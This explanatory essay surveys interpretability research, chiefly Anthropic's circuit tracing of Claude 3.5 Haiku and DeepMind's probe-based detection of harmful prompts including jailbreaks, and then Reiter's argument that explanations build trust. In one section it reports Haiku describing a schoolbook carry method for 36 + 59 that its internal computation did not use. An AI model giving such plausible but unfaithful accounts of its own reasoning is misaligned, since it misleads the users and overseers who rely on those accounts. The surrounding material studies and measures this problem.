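Research on BERT showed that single activations often respond to unrelated things, and that a probe finds only the properties someone thought to look for. In March 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, published two papers meant to address both problems. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, arrived at particular answers. Claude models have become far more capable since then, but the study is a good example because it follows a computation from prompt to answer and then tests the result.

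### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a much longer list, called its dictionary. Researchers call these entries features. They train the autoencoder separately, on activations recorded from the language model.

For a list of activations $x$, the encoder computes a strength for every feature, $a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x)$, where $\sigma$ sets negative and small values to zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a$. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

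$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{penalty on active features}).$$

The first term is smaller when the reconstruction is accurate, the second when few features are active, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The earlier example of superposition, with three features stored in two numbers, shows why the penalty is necessary. A text with only the second feature active gives the numbers (−0.5, 0.87). Feature strengths of (0, 1, 0) reproduce them, but so do (1, 2, 1), because the three arrows add up to zero. The penalty favours (0, 1, 0), which is right for this text. It would be wrong for a text with strengths (1, 2, 1), so the method depends on few features being active at once.

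The Anthropic researchers used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input to a feed-forward step and predicts that step's output, so it can take the step's place. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the feature strengths at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

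$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each piece of text. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features did not capture a substantial part of what the feed-forward steps compute.

Training produces features without labels, so the researchers labeled each one by reading passages that activate it, from the strongest activations down to nearly zero, and checking which output words it makes more likely. Features in early layers often respond to a particular word, and features in late layers often make a particular word more likely, so these are the easiest to label. For the more abstract features in between, the researchers also considered which other features each one connects to. They sometimes started from automatically generated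 labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

Labelling a feature from text passages is uncomfortably close to the procedure that produced the illusion about BERT's neurons, in which the top sentences from one text collection suggested a meaning that other collections contradicted. Looking at weaker activations and at the feature's effect on the output should help, but researchers still make mistakes. Arithmetic allows an unusually thorough check, because researchers can run every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found many errors in the labels they had based on text passages alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be much less accurate for things like degrees of refusal, where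 no complete list of cases exists.

Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries tended to split them more finely.

### Building a graph and testing it

The next step is to build a replacement model that uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the feed-forward steps, while attention works as before. Errors accumulate because each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers below. For a small research model with 18 layers, the replacement's most likely next piece of text matched the original's in 50% of cases. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure does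 not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error (21.7% against 11.5%).

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. They add the error in each reconstruction back as an "error node" and fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but part of that output comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The two models may also reach the output in different ways.

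With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's direct influence on another is linear, and an attribution graph records these influences. Its nodes are the active features, the pieces of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect on $t$ of one unit of $s$. A feature with strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, for example, and all such contributions add up to the input that $t$ receives.

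Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers remove nodes and edges that have little effect on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain. People then group related features by hand, because none of the automatic methods the researchers tried was good enough.

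One of the simplest examples from Lindsey and colleagues is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

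To test whether this account of the replacement model also holds for Haiku, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it produce words that are not capitals. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

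The swap shows that Haiku used the information about Texas, whereas a probe could have shown only that the information was present in the activations. The evidence is still coarser than the graph, because the researchers changed whole groups of features at once. They also typically chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they relied mostly on changes in the model's final output.

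A broader test compared the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse in later layers.

The cross-layer design can also misrepresent the model's computation. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, a transcoder trained one layer at a time gave a path through seven successive "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but may hide steps that the model takes.

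### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known result concerns the sum 36 + 59. The researchers found several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another uses only the final digits. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table then activates "the sum ends in 5". The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so these two facts determine the answer.

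Interventions supported the division into paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the final-digit path collapsed but the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact. The model output 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the final digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking such numerical patterns "with a grain of salt". The experiments support the separation of the paths better than they support any exact account of what a damaged path computes.

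The table-like feature also appeared in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the publication year, 1995. That year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This result makes the feature's label more convincing because it comes from a very different kind of text and includes an intervention.

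The researchers then asked Haiku for the answer in one word. It gave 95, and they asked how it had got there. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, and the paths through them did not include a carrying step. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic directly. Its explanation therefore need not match the method it used.

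Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 is plausible but not faithful. The mathematics is correct, so a user who checks it will rightly conclude that the sum is 95, which they could also have verified with a calculator. But the user would be wrong to predict the model's behaviour from the account. For instance, someone who believed it might expect the model to make fewer mistakes on sums without a carry, but the paths in the graph don't support that expectation. A sound justification can therefore support trust in one answer, but not in the process that will produce the next.

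This example shows that a correct answer followed by a correct explanation is not good evidence that the explanation describes what the model did. But it is a single case with an easy task, and Haiku gave its explanation after answering, so the example doesn't settle whether reasoning that a model writes before answering is faithful.

### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph is readable, an expert can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Testing the findings by intervention can take longer. Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words,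 but a modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

Many of the failures come from attention. The graphs take attention weights as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why it moved. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options, Haiku correctly chose option B. The graph traced this choice to features that mark the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

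In other cases, error nodes hide the computation. Haiku refused a request for malware in garbled spelling, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a model sometimes gives an answer because a feature was suppressed.

These gaps matter to anyone who hopes to certify a model as safe by looking inside it. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they found no problem with a model using their method, that would be only very modest evidence that it is not dangerous, because they could easily have missed something.

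### Simple probes do better at detection

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these autoencoders outperform tools that need less compute at detecting, from a model's activations, whether a user is asking for something harmful. They used Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, and trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training set.

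An ordinary linear probe handled the new prompts better than detectors based on a few autoencoder features. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a linear probe can use every activation and might pick up accidental patterns, whereas a few meaningful features should capture the concept itself. The probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Detectors based on a single feature could not fit even the training data. Those with about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the probe on new prompts.

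Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap, partly because the autoencoder loses relevant information. A linear probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts when trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations.

The autoencoder did help check the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the test is slightly unfair to autoencoders.

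DeepMind's team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith and colleagues suspect that the field has invested too much in them, though they do not call them useless, and they are also pessimistic about transcoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines could match autoencoders even at tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting accidental patterns in data. Autoencoders performed better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers say they were repeatedly misled by early improvements that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

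Smith and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Trenton Bricken and others, in whose work autoencoder features had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse. They also admit that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might be bad at detecting it.

The more important defence of tracing is that it can reveal computation researchers did not know to look for, which a test of detection does not measure. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already know what they want to detect. Lindsey and colleagues accept that probes may be enough once a researcher has a hypothesis, but think that finding the hypothesis will often be the hardest part. For example, when they studied how the language model Haiku writes rhyming poems, they expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of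 a line, so they would probably have had no reason to train a probe for planning. They found that features for possible rhyming words were often active before the line began. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with it in 70% of cases.

Both positions fit the evidence so far. A linear probe takes less compute to monitor a known risk and was more accurate in DeepMind's test. The evidence that dictionaries help researchers discover unexpected mechanisms consists of individual successes. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no blinded comparison and that their view of what they could have guessed in advance is subjective.

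Anthropic released its tools for the method in May 2025, so other groups can now try it. Several have built their own versions, according to Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore such graphs. The models it lists as supported have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, so much of this open work is on models far smaller than leading chatbots.

### Models that reason without words

Most reasoning models write their intermediate steps as text, which users can read. Latent reasoning models instead feed the final layer's activations directly back in as the next input at each step, without first turning them into a word. This can save computation, but users can no longer read the reasoning and can inspect it only by decoding the activations.

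In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two methods for training latent reasoning models, Coconut and CODI. They applied each method to two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. The resulting models took six latent steps before answering.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the latent steps mattered by stopping the models early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers with no latent steps at all, so any explanation of those steps would have described computation that the answers rarely depended on. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut solves these puzzles by searching many paths in parallel.

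The steps did matter on primary-school arithmetic problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read them by treating each list of activations as if the model were about to output a word, and looking at the ten most likely words. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps to find her total time are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 each appeared as the most likely word at some point, in that order.

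The researchers could find a complete expected solution in 65–93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and in 24–36% of wrongly answered ones. Solutions taken at random from other problems appeared in only 2–8% of cases, so the method doesn't just find whatever solution one looks for. The high figures depend on a generous rule that lets numbers from the question count as part of the solution. Without this rule, the rate for correct answers fell to 8–17% for three of the four models.

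A second method finds the steps of a solution without knowing the solution in advance. It proposes a calculation for each step, changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes as the calculation predicts. For Coconut with GPT-2, the method found a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. It found solutions much less often for wrong answers, so a failure to find readable steps could be a warning that the answer may be wrong.

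Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models use the decoded steps, because they changed the question rather than the activations. They also trained these models on worked solutions, which may be why the steps are readable. A larger model that learned latent reasoning from the start might have steps that look nothing like a textbook solution.

### Who wants to see inside

Researchers who study text models and people who use them seem to want different things from interpretability. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) collected 14,676 papers and used a language model to select and classify the 2,009 relevant ones. They checked a sample of 100 by hand and found that over 90% of the labels were correct. Explanations of how internal components work were five times as common in natural language processing as in other fields. Among papers from other fields that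 used large language models, 48.7% relied on explanations written in ordinary language.

Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who don't develop such models care less about their internals. Their data fit that conclusion, but they counted papers rather than surveying people. The "non-developers" are mostly researchers in fields such as medicine and social science, not patients or chatbot users. Calderon and Reichart also offer convenience as an explanation. LIME comes in a popular software package, and asking a chatbot to explain itself takes one sentence. Needs also differ between fields. Healthcare papers mostly explain individual decisions, while neuroscientists often examine internal activations to compare them with brain activity.

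The people who build these tools often have users in mind. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners in natural language processing, rather than users, about why interpretability and analysis work is important. Of these, 90% chose understanding what models can and cannot do, 66% chose explaining models to users, and 59% chose making models more trustworthy.

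The Anthropic papers test whether graphs predict the effects of interventions. None of this work measures how laypeople respond to seeing a model's features, or whether the graphs change a reader's trust. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that in medicine, interpretability could raise trust in a model's output, or lower it where appropriate. They also report that raw graphs are of little use without a good interface, and that their own interface takes time to learn.

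A doctor or patient would therefore see a much simpler diagram, perhaps a few boxes with names such as "Texas" and "say Austin". Experts would have chosen, named and grouped the features shown and left out the rest. Such a diagram could look authoritative even where a label was wrong or where error nodes accounted for most of the result, and a layperson could not tell. Jacovi and colleagues' test of warranted trust, in which researchers secretly change the model, could show whether such diagrams inform people or only persuade them.

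## Reiter's 2019 argument that explanations build trust

A doctor who cannot read a graph of a model's features can still read a sentence explaining the model's advice. Natural language generation (NLG) is the study of programs that write such sentences. Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen had worked in NLG since his PhD when he turned to explanations of AI. In July 2019 he published a blog post, *NLG and Explainable AI* (Reiter, 2019), in which he said he was still learning about the subject. He then expanded it into a short paper, *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (Reiter, 2019).

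Both texts are about explanations in ordinary language, not the inspection of parameters or activations, and neither contains an experiment on trust. The claim about trust takes up only a few lines of the paper, but they give a reason for an idea that many researchers had assumed.

### Three purposes of explanation

NLG researchers judge a text by whether it achieves its goal, such as helping someone make a decision. Reiter applies this principle to explanations of AI systems and lists three purposes an explanation can have.

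- **Debugging.** An explanation can help developers find faults in their own system. Reiter puts LIME here, as a tool for choosing between models and improving them.
- **Scrutability.** An explanation can help users notice mistakes. This matters most when the user knows something the system doesn't. A medical system that reads only the patient's record, for example, cannot see the patient.
- **Trust.** In medicine and engineering, AI systems usually make recommendations to professionals, who are legally and morally liable if they accept one and something goes wrong. Reiter concludes: "Hence systems which are not trusted will not be used."

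Reiter calls the list far from complete and credits earlier work by his former student Nava Tintarev. In a later lecture, Tintarev (2023) defined the trust purpose as increasing users' confidence in the system. Reiter's blog post also equates trust with confidence, and neither definition requires that confidence to be justified.

These purposes can conflict, since an explanation that exposes a mistake makes the system more scrutable but should also lower the user's trust in that recommendation. Reiter does not discuss this conflict, although it affects his argument. A doctor who will be held responsible for a bad decision has at least as much reason to want mistakes exposed as to want to feel confident.

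### The argument step by step

Reiter does not set out his argument formally, but it needs roughly the following steps to get from liability to the conclusion that explanations will lead more professionals to use a system.

| Step | Kind of claim | Support in Reiter's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who accept a recommendation are liable if it goes wrong | Legal and moral | He asserts it without citing cases |
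| People who would be liable do not use systems they distrust | Empirical | He infers it from liability |
| Explanations raise trust | Empirical | He lists trust as a purpose of explanations, not as a measured effect |
| Lack of trust is what keeps professionals from using the system | Empirical | He does not discuss it |

The claim about liability is plausible for doctors and engineers, but it limits the argument's scope. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, or who is paid to label film reviews in an experiment, is not liable for anything. Experiments on such people can test whether explanations raise trust, but not whether liability makes trust necessary.

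It seems reasonable to expect that professionals who are liable for their decisions will tend not to use systems they distrust, if they are free to choose. This is not a universal rule, because people sometimes follow such systems anyway, for instance when an employer insists.

If nobody uses a system they distrust, then trust is necessary for use, but it may not be sufficient. Explanations could make doctors trust a system completely, and they still might not use it for some other reason. Eleven days before his post on explanation, Reiter (2019) published another in which he asked why hospitals did not use research software such as BabyTalk, a group of programs that summarise data from neonatal intensive care. He wrote that most research software never enters everyday use. Explanations would not fix one cause he gave, which is that research projects neglect maintenance, regulatory approval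 and change management.

The nearest thing to evidence in the paper and the blog post is a historical example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1950s, researchers had regression models that diagnosed some diseases reasonably well, but doctors were reluctant to use them. Reiter thinks this was partly because the models combined many features at once instead of presenting a causal story about a few. The example shows that a model can work well and still go unused, but not that doctors would have used these models if someone had added a causal story.

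### Four challenges

Most of the paper is about what a good explanation would require. Reiter starts with a human-written example from a 1993 report for an oil company that was deciding whether to drill a well. Its writers thought it unlikely that water or gas lay very close to the well, since a test had produced only minor amounts of water. They also thought a gas cap above the oil was unlikely, because the reservoir pressure of 327.7 bar was well above the 273 bar at which gas would start to separate from the oil.

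Reiter draws several lessons from this passage. Its purpose is to inform a drilling decision that a small amount of water would not change, so it is not wrong if some water is present. It uses terms that engineers and geologists understand, connects its facts into an argument, and expresses uncertainty with words such as "possibility" and "unlikely". Reiter then sets researchers four challenges.

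Vague language such as "minor amounts of water" may be easier to understand than a measurement, because people tend to think in qualitative terms. But a reader may take "minor" to mean something the writer did not intend, so researchers need methods for deciding when a vague word is safe.

The concepts an explanation uses also matter. Reiter had helped colleagues evaluate a program that explained how an AI system classified leaves. They showed its explanations to an ecology professor, who struggled with some because they used features he didn't normally use to classify leaves. This is one expert's reaction, but the problem is likely to be worse for neural text models, because the features researchers find inside them come from training and need not match any concept a specialist uses.

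Reiter wants explanations to warn users about problems with the data behind a model's answer. A lung-cancer model trained only on Americans may be inaccurate for a woman in Delhi who has been malnourished most of her life and breathes heavily polluted air. A model may also give an answer for an adopted man who doesn't know his family history, even though the missing information makes the answer less reliable. An honest warning should lower the woman's trust in her result, so Reiter is not arguing for raising trust regardless of quality.

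Reiter asks whether people can reliably estimate trust or scrutability just by reading and rating explanations, and whether researchers should first check the explanations for accuracy. His blog post says researchers should measure scrutability by giving people recommendations with explanations and counting how many of the mistaken recommendations they detect. To measure trust, researchers can ask people, or they can measure how explanations affect long-term use, which Reiter calls "better but much harder". His argument is about whether people use a system, so a higher trust rating would support only one step of it, and only data on use can test all of it.

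The remaining challenge is to present numerical reasoning as a narrative in which words like "because" and "although" connect a few important facts. Reiter thinks people understand such narratives better than lists of numbers, but a narrative may describe the model less accurately.

### A better story but a worse description

Reiter's example is John, a 67-year-old white man who finished high school, has smoked a pack a day for 50 years and has no family history of lung cancer. An online calculator puts his risk of developing the disease within six years at 6%. According to Reiter, the most accurate explanation lists these facts and the result. People would probably better understand being told that John may develop lung cancer because he has smoked for so long, even though nobody in his family has had it. Reiter concedes that this is "not the most accurate way of describing how the model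 works", since the model does not sort facts into good and bad.

An invented model shows what the story loses. Suppose an average adult has a 1% risk, which is odds of 1 to 99. John's smoking multiplies the odds by 4, his age by 2 and his lack of family history by 0.8, and nothing else matters. His odds are then

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 4 \times 2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.065,$$

which is a risk of about 6%. Without the effect of age, his risk would be about 3%. Without the effect of family history, it would be about 7.5%. The story therefore mentions the weakest of the three influences and omits one that doubles the odds. If someone had entered John's age wrongly, a doctor who read only the story would have no chance to notice, so the explanation might increase trust while making the system less scrutable.

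A story can accurately explain a model this simple, for example by stating that John's smoking and age put him well above the average risk and that his family history lowers it slightly. The words "above" and "lowers" are faithful because they compare him with a stated average. The plain list is less complete than it looks because it gives the facts without the weights.

Writing an accurate story about a neural network is much harder, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Reiter hopes to present explanations as causal narratives "even if the underlying AI reasoner does not work this way", though he admits that this may sometimes be impossible. He compares the problem to recognising his son, which he does easily but cannot explain. He could write a description that would help a stranger pick his son out, but it would not describe how Reiter recognises him or help anyone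 predict when he might mistake another boy for his son.

As with Haiku's schoolbook account of 36 + 59, a sound narrative explanation about John can support a decision about him but is a poor guide to how the model will treat the next patient. Reiter's preference for narrative therefore makes sense for helping someone understand a particular recommendation, but it is risky if the aim is to make people trust the model.

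### Doctors and auditors

The idea that professionals will not accept unexplained advice was common in research on expert systems long before neural text models. These programs reason with rules and facts supplied by human specialists. They can list the rules they applied, so an explanation that follows those rules is almost guaranteed to be faithful to their reasoning.

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 doctors about computer systems that give medical advice. Eighty-five had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not registered. The doctors rated 15 possible requirements for such systems on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

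| Requirement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Simulate doctors' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

The doctors ranked the ability to explain first and did not demand perfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, no matter how accurate its diagnoses were.

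That conclusion goes further than their data. The doctors said what they would want from such systems, but they did not try systems with and without explanations. The sample also favoured people interested in the subject, since only 41% of the doctors contacted outside the course returned the questionnaire. Reiter emphasises liability, but on average the doctors thought it slightly unlikely that these systems would cause serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice.

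Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. They reported knowing an average of 25.5 computing concepts, up from 15.0, and their demands had risen. But learning how computers work did not make these doctors noticeably more accepting of medical computing applications. The number they found acceptable was already high, and rose only from 5.8 to 6.0 out of 8.

Fourteen years later, Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, noted that there was still little empirical evidence that explanations influence acceptance. They tested whether they do with 20 practising auditors and a simulated expert system. According to a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the auditors all had more than six years' experience, and the case concerned an imaginary company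 that sold medical products. Each auditor rated their belief in six of the system's conclusions, looked at an explanation chosen from three types, and rated their belief again.

- A trace gave the steps the system had taken to reach the conclusion.
- A justification gave the causal argument behind those steps.
- A strategy explanation described the system's overall plan for solving the problem.

The auditors believed the conclusions more after reading explanations, and justifications changed their views most. This directly supports the claim that explanations make advice more acceptable. A record of the system's own steps was less persuasive, which fits Reiter's view that people want causal reasons.

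The study has important limits. It had no control group that rated the conclusions twice without seeing an explanation, so it cannot show how much of the change came from thinking about the case again. The experimenters wrote both the conclusions and the explanations. More importantly, they measured the auditors' belief in the conclusions, not their ability to tell good conclusions from bad ones. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Those are also the fields where a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer would be hardest to detect.

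### Wolves, huskies and snow

Three years before Reiter, Ribeiro and colleagues opened the paper that introduced LIME with almost the same claim, that people who do not trust a model or a prediction will not use it. But in their best-known experiment with people, trust fell.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad image classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photos stood in front of snow and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, all correct except for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they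 thought it worked. Then they saw the same pictures with the parts that LIME had identified as important, and answered again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Here the explanations helped people judge the model correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The participants also had technical training and were looking at an obvious flaw, so the task was closer to debugging than to a doctor deciding whether to follow advice. The experiment included no good classifier, so it can't show whether the explanations would have preserved or increased deserved trust.

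A second experiment, which used text, did include a better model. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two versions of their classifier for posts about Christianity and atheism. The original scored 94.0% on posts from the same newsgroups but only 57.3% on web pages about religion. They trained the other version after removing many misleading words, and it scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Someone who relied on the newsgroup scores would therefore have chosen the worse model. Online workers without expertise in machine learning looked at explanations from both models side by side, and most picked the better one. No group saw the same documents without explanations, so the experiment does not isolate what the explanations added. Still, it shows people can use explanations to decide which model to trust, which is more valuable than a general increase in trust.

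### Trust or trustworthiness

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, named the explainability-trust hypothesis and argued that researchers should not assume it holds in general. They collected a dozen statements from the literature that treat explanations as a way to raise trust, but pointed out that the evidence is mixed. Some studies found that explanations increased trust, others found no effect, and one, by René Kizilcec and colleagues, found that too much information reduced trust.

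They suggest three reasons why an explanation may fail to raise trust:

1. The person already trusts the system as much as possible.
2. The explanation reveals a problem with the system.
3. The person cannot understand the explanation or use it to evaluate the system.

The snow explanations clearly revealed a problem, and the ecology professor had trouble understanding the leaf explanations. Kästner and colleagues also cite studies in which some people trusted automated systems very highly from the start, which leaves little room for an increase. They consider these reasons plausible and call for research on whether they explain the failures. If users cannot understand an explanation, developers should rewrite it, but if it reveals a real fault, lower trust is the right result.

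A more recent experiment suggests that people might like explanations but not act on them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), professionals evaluated a prototype that recommended work schedules. They welcomed the explanations and looked more at the part of the screen that contained them. Four participants explicitly linked the explanations to higher trust or greater willingness to act on the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. The researchers suspect that the presence of explanations reassured people, who did not evaluate their content. They also think their design may not have made the explanations prominent and concise enough. The result does not rule out a small effect, but it supports Reiter's doubts about asking people what they think of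 an explanation.

Kästner and colleagues recommend that developers aim first for trustworthiness. They define it by the two conditions given earlier, proper working and justified belief, and tie it to a particular person and context. Working properly includes more than meeting the written specification, so a hiring system must also be fair. A new cancer-detection system might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works.

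They give three arguments for this priority. The practical one is that developers have much more control over how a system works than over people's attitudes, which also depend on marketing, past experience and what friends think. The moral one is that an untrustworthy system can do great harm if people trust it, as when a judge relies on a racist risk assessment, whereas a good system that people don't trust usually does less harm. Finally, trust in a bad system is likely to collapse when it fails, while a good system can earn more trust over time.

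Explanations are still useful on this view, because an accurate one can give the oncologist good reason to believe that the system works. Kästner and colleagues present this as a philosophical point about justification, not as a finding about what people believe. But good test results on similar patients might justify the oncologist's belief as well as an explanation would, or better.

The definition also doesn't rule out explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Kästner and colleagues use an internalist notion of justification, in which a belief is justified, roughly, by reasons available to the person who holds it. A convincing but false explanation could seem to provide such reasons. If the system happened to work properly, it might then count as trustworthy even though the user was wrong about how it worked. Requiring accurate explanations would solve this problem, and their discussion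 of how explanations help already refers to accurate ones.

Reiter's liability argument seems to support trustworthiness better than trust, because a doctor who has to defend a decision needs good grounds for having followed the system, not just confidence in it. But his worry about unused systems still applies. Kästner and colleagues expect a good system to gain trust as people have good experiences with it, which cannot happen until someone starts using it. The regression models of the 1950s apparently never came into use. It therefore still matters whether explanations can persuade people to try a system that deserves it.

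### Reiter's later work

The main change in Reiter's later writing on explanations is that he pays more attention to information that users need but the model does not contain.

*Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023), which Reiter co-authored, tested written explanations for decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of simple questions. In one example, a model predicts whether a nursery will give a child a priority place. Children who already have good childcare usually go on the waiting list (54%) and rarely get priority (11%), so a parent might expect the waiting list. The explanation acknowledges this expectation, then adds that children with good childcare but average health, whose parents' work situation is challenging, almost always get priority.

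Participants generally rated such explanations at least as highly as ones that simply followed the model's questions, and valued them especially when the prediction was unexpected. They judged whether the explanations were complete, helped them understand the AI's reasoning and encouraged them to act on its predictions. Maruf and colleagues cite Reiter's 2019 paper when they mention trust as another possible aim. Their study develops his ideas about narrative, but it does not test his claim about trust because it did not measure trust.

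Reiter's recent blog posts draw on OPIS, an online tool that predicts the chance of success with IVF. In *communicating uncertainty to non experts* (Reiter, 2024), he reports that many users had health information they considered relevant, such as a high body-mass index or smoking, that the tool did not ask for. They wanted to know whether they could trust a prediction that ignored it. Answering them requires knowing which data the developers had and why they left things out. In some cases, the developers had the information but dropped it because it made little difference. Reiter concludes that a good explanation cannot come from the model alone.

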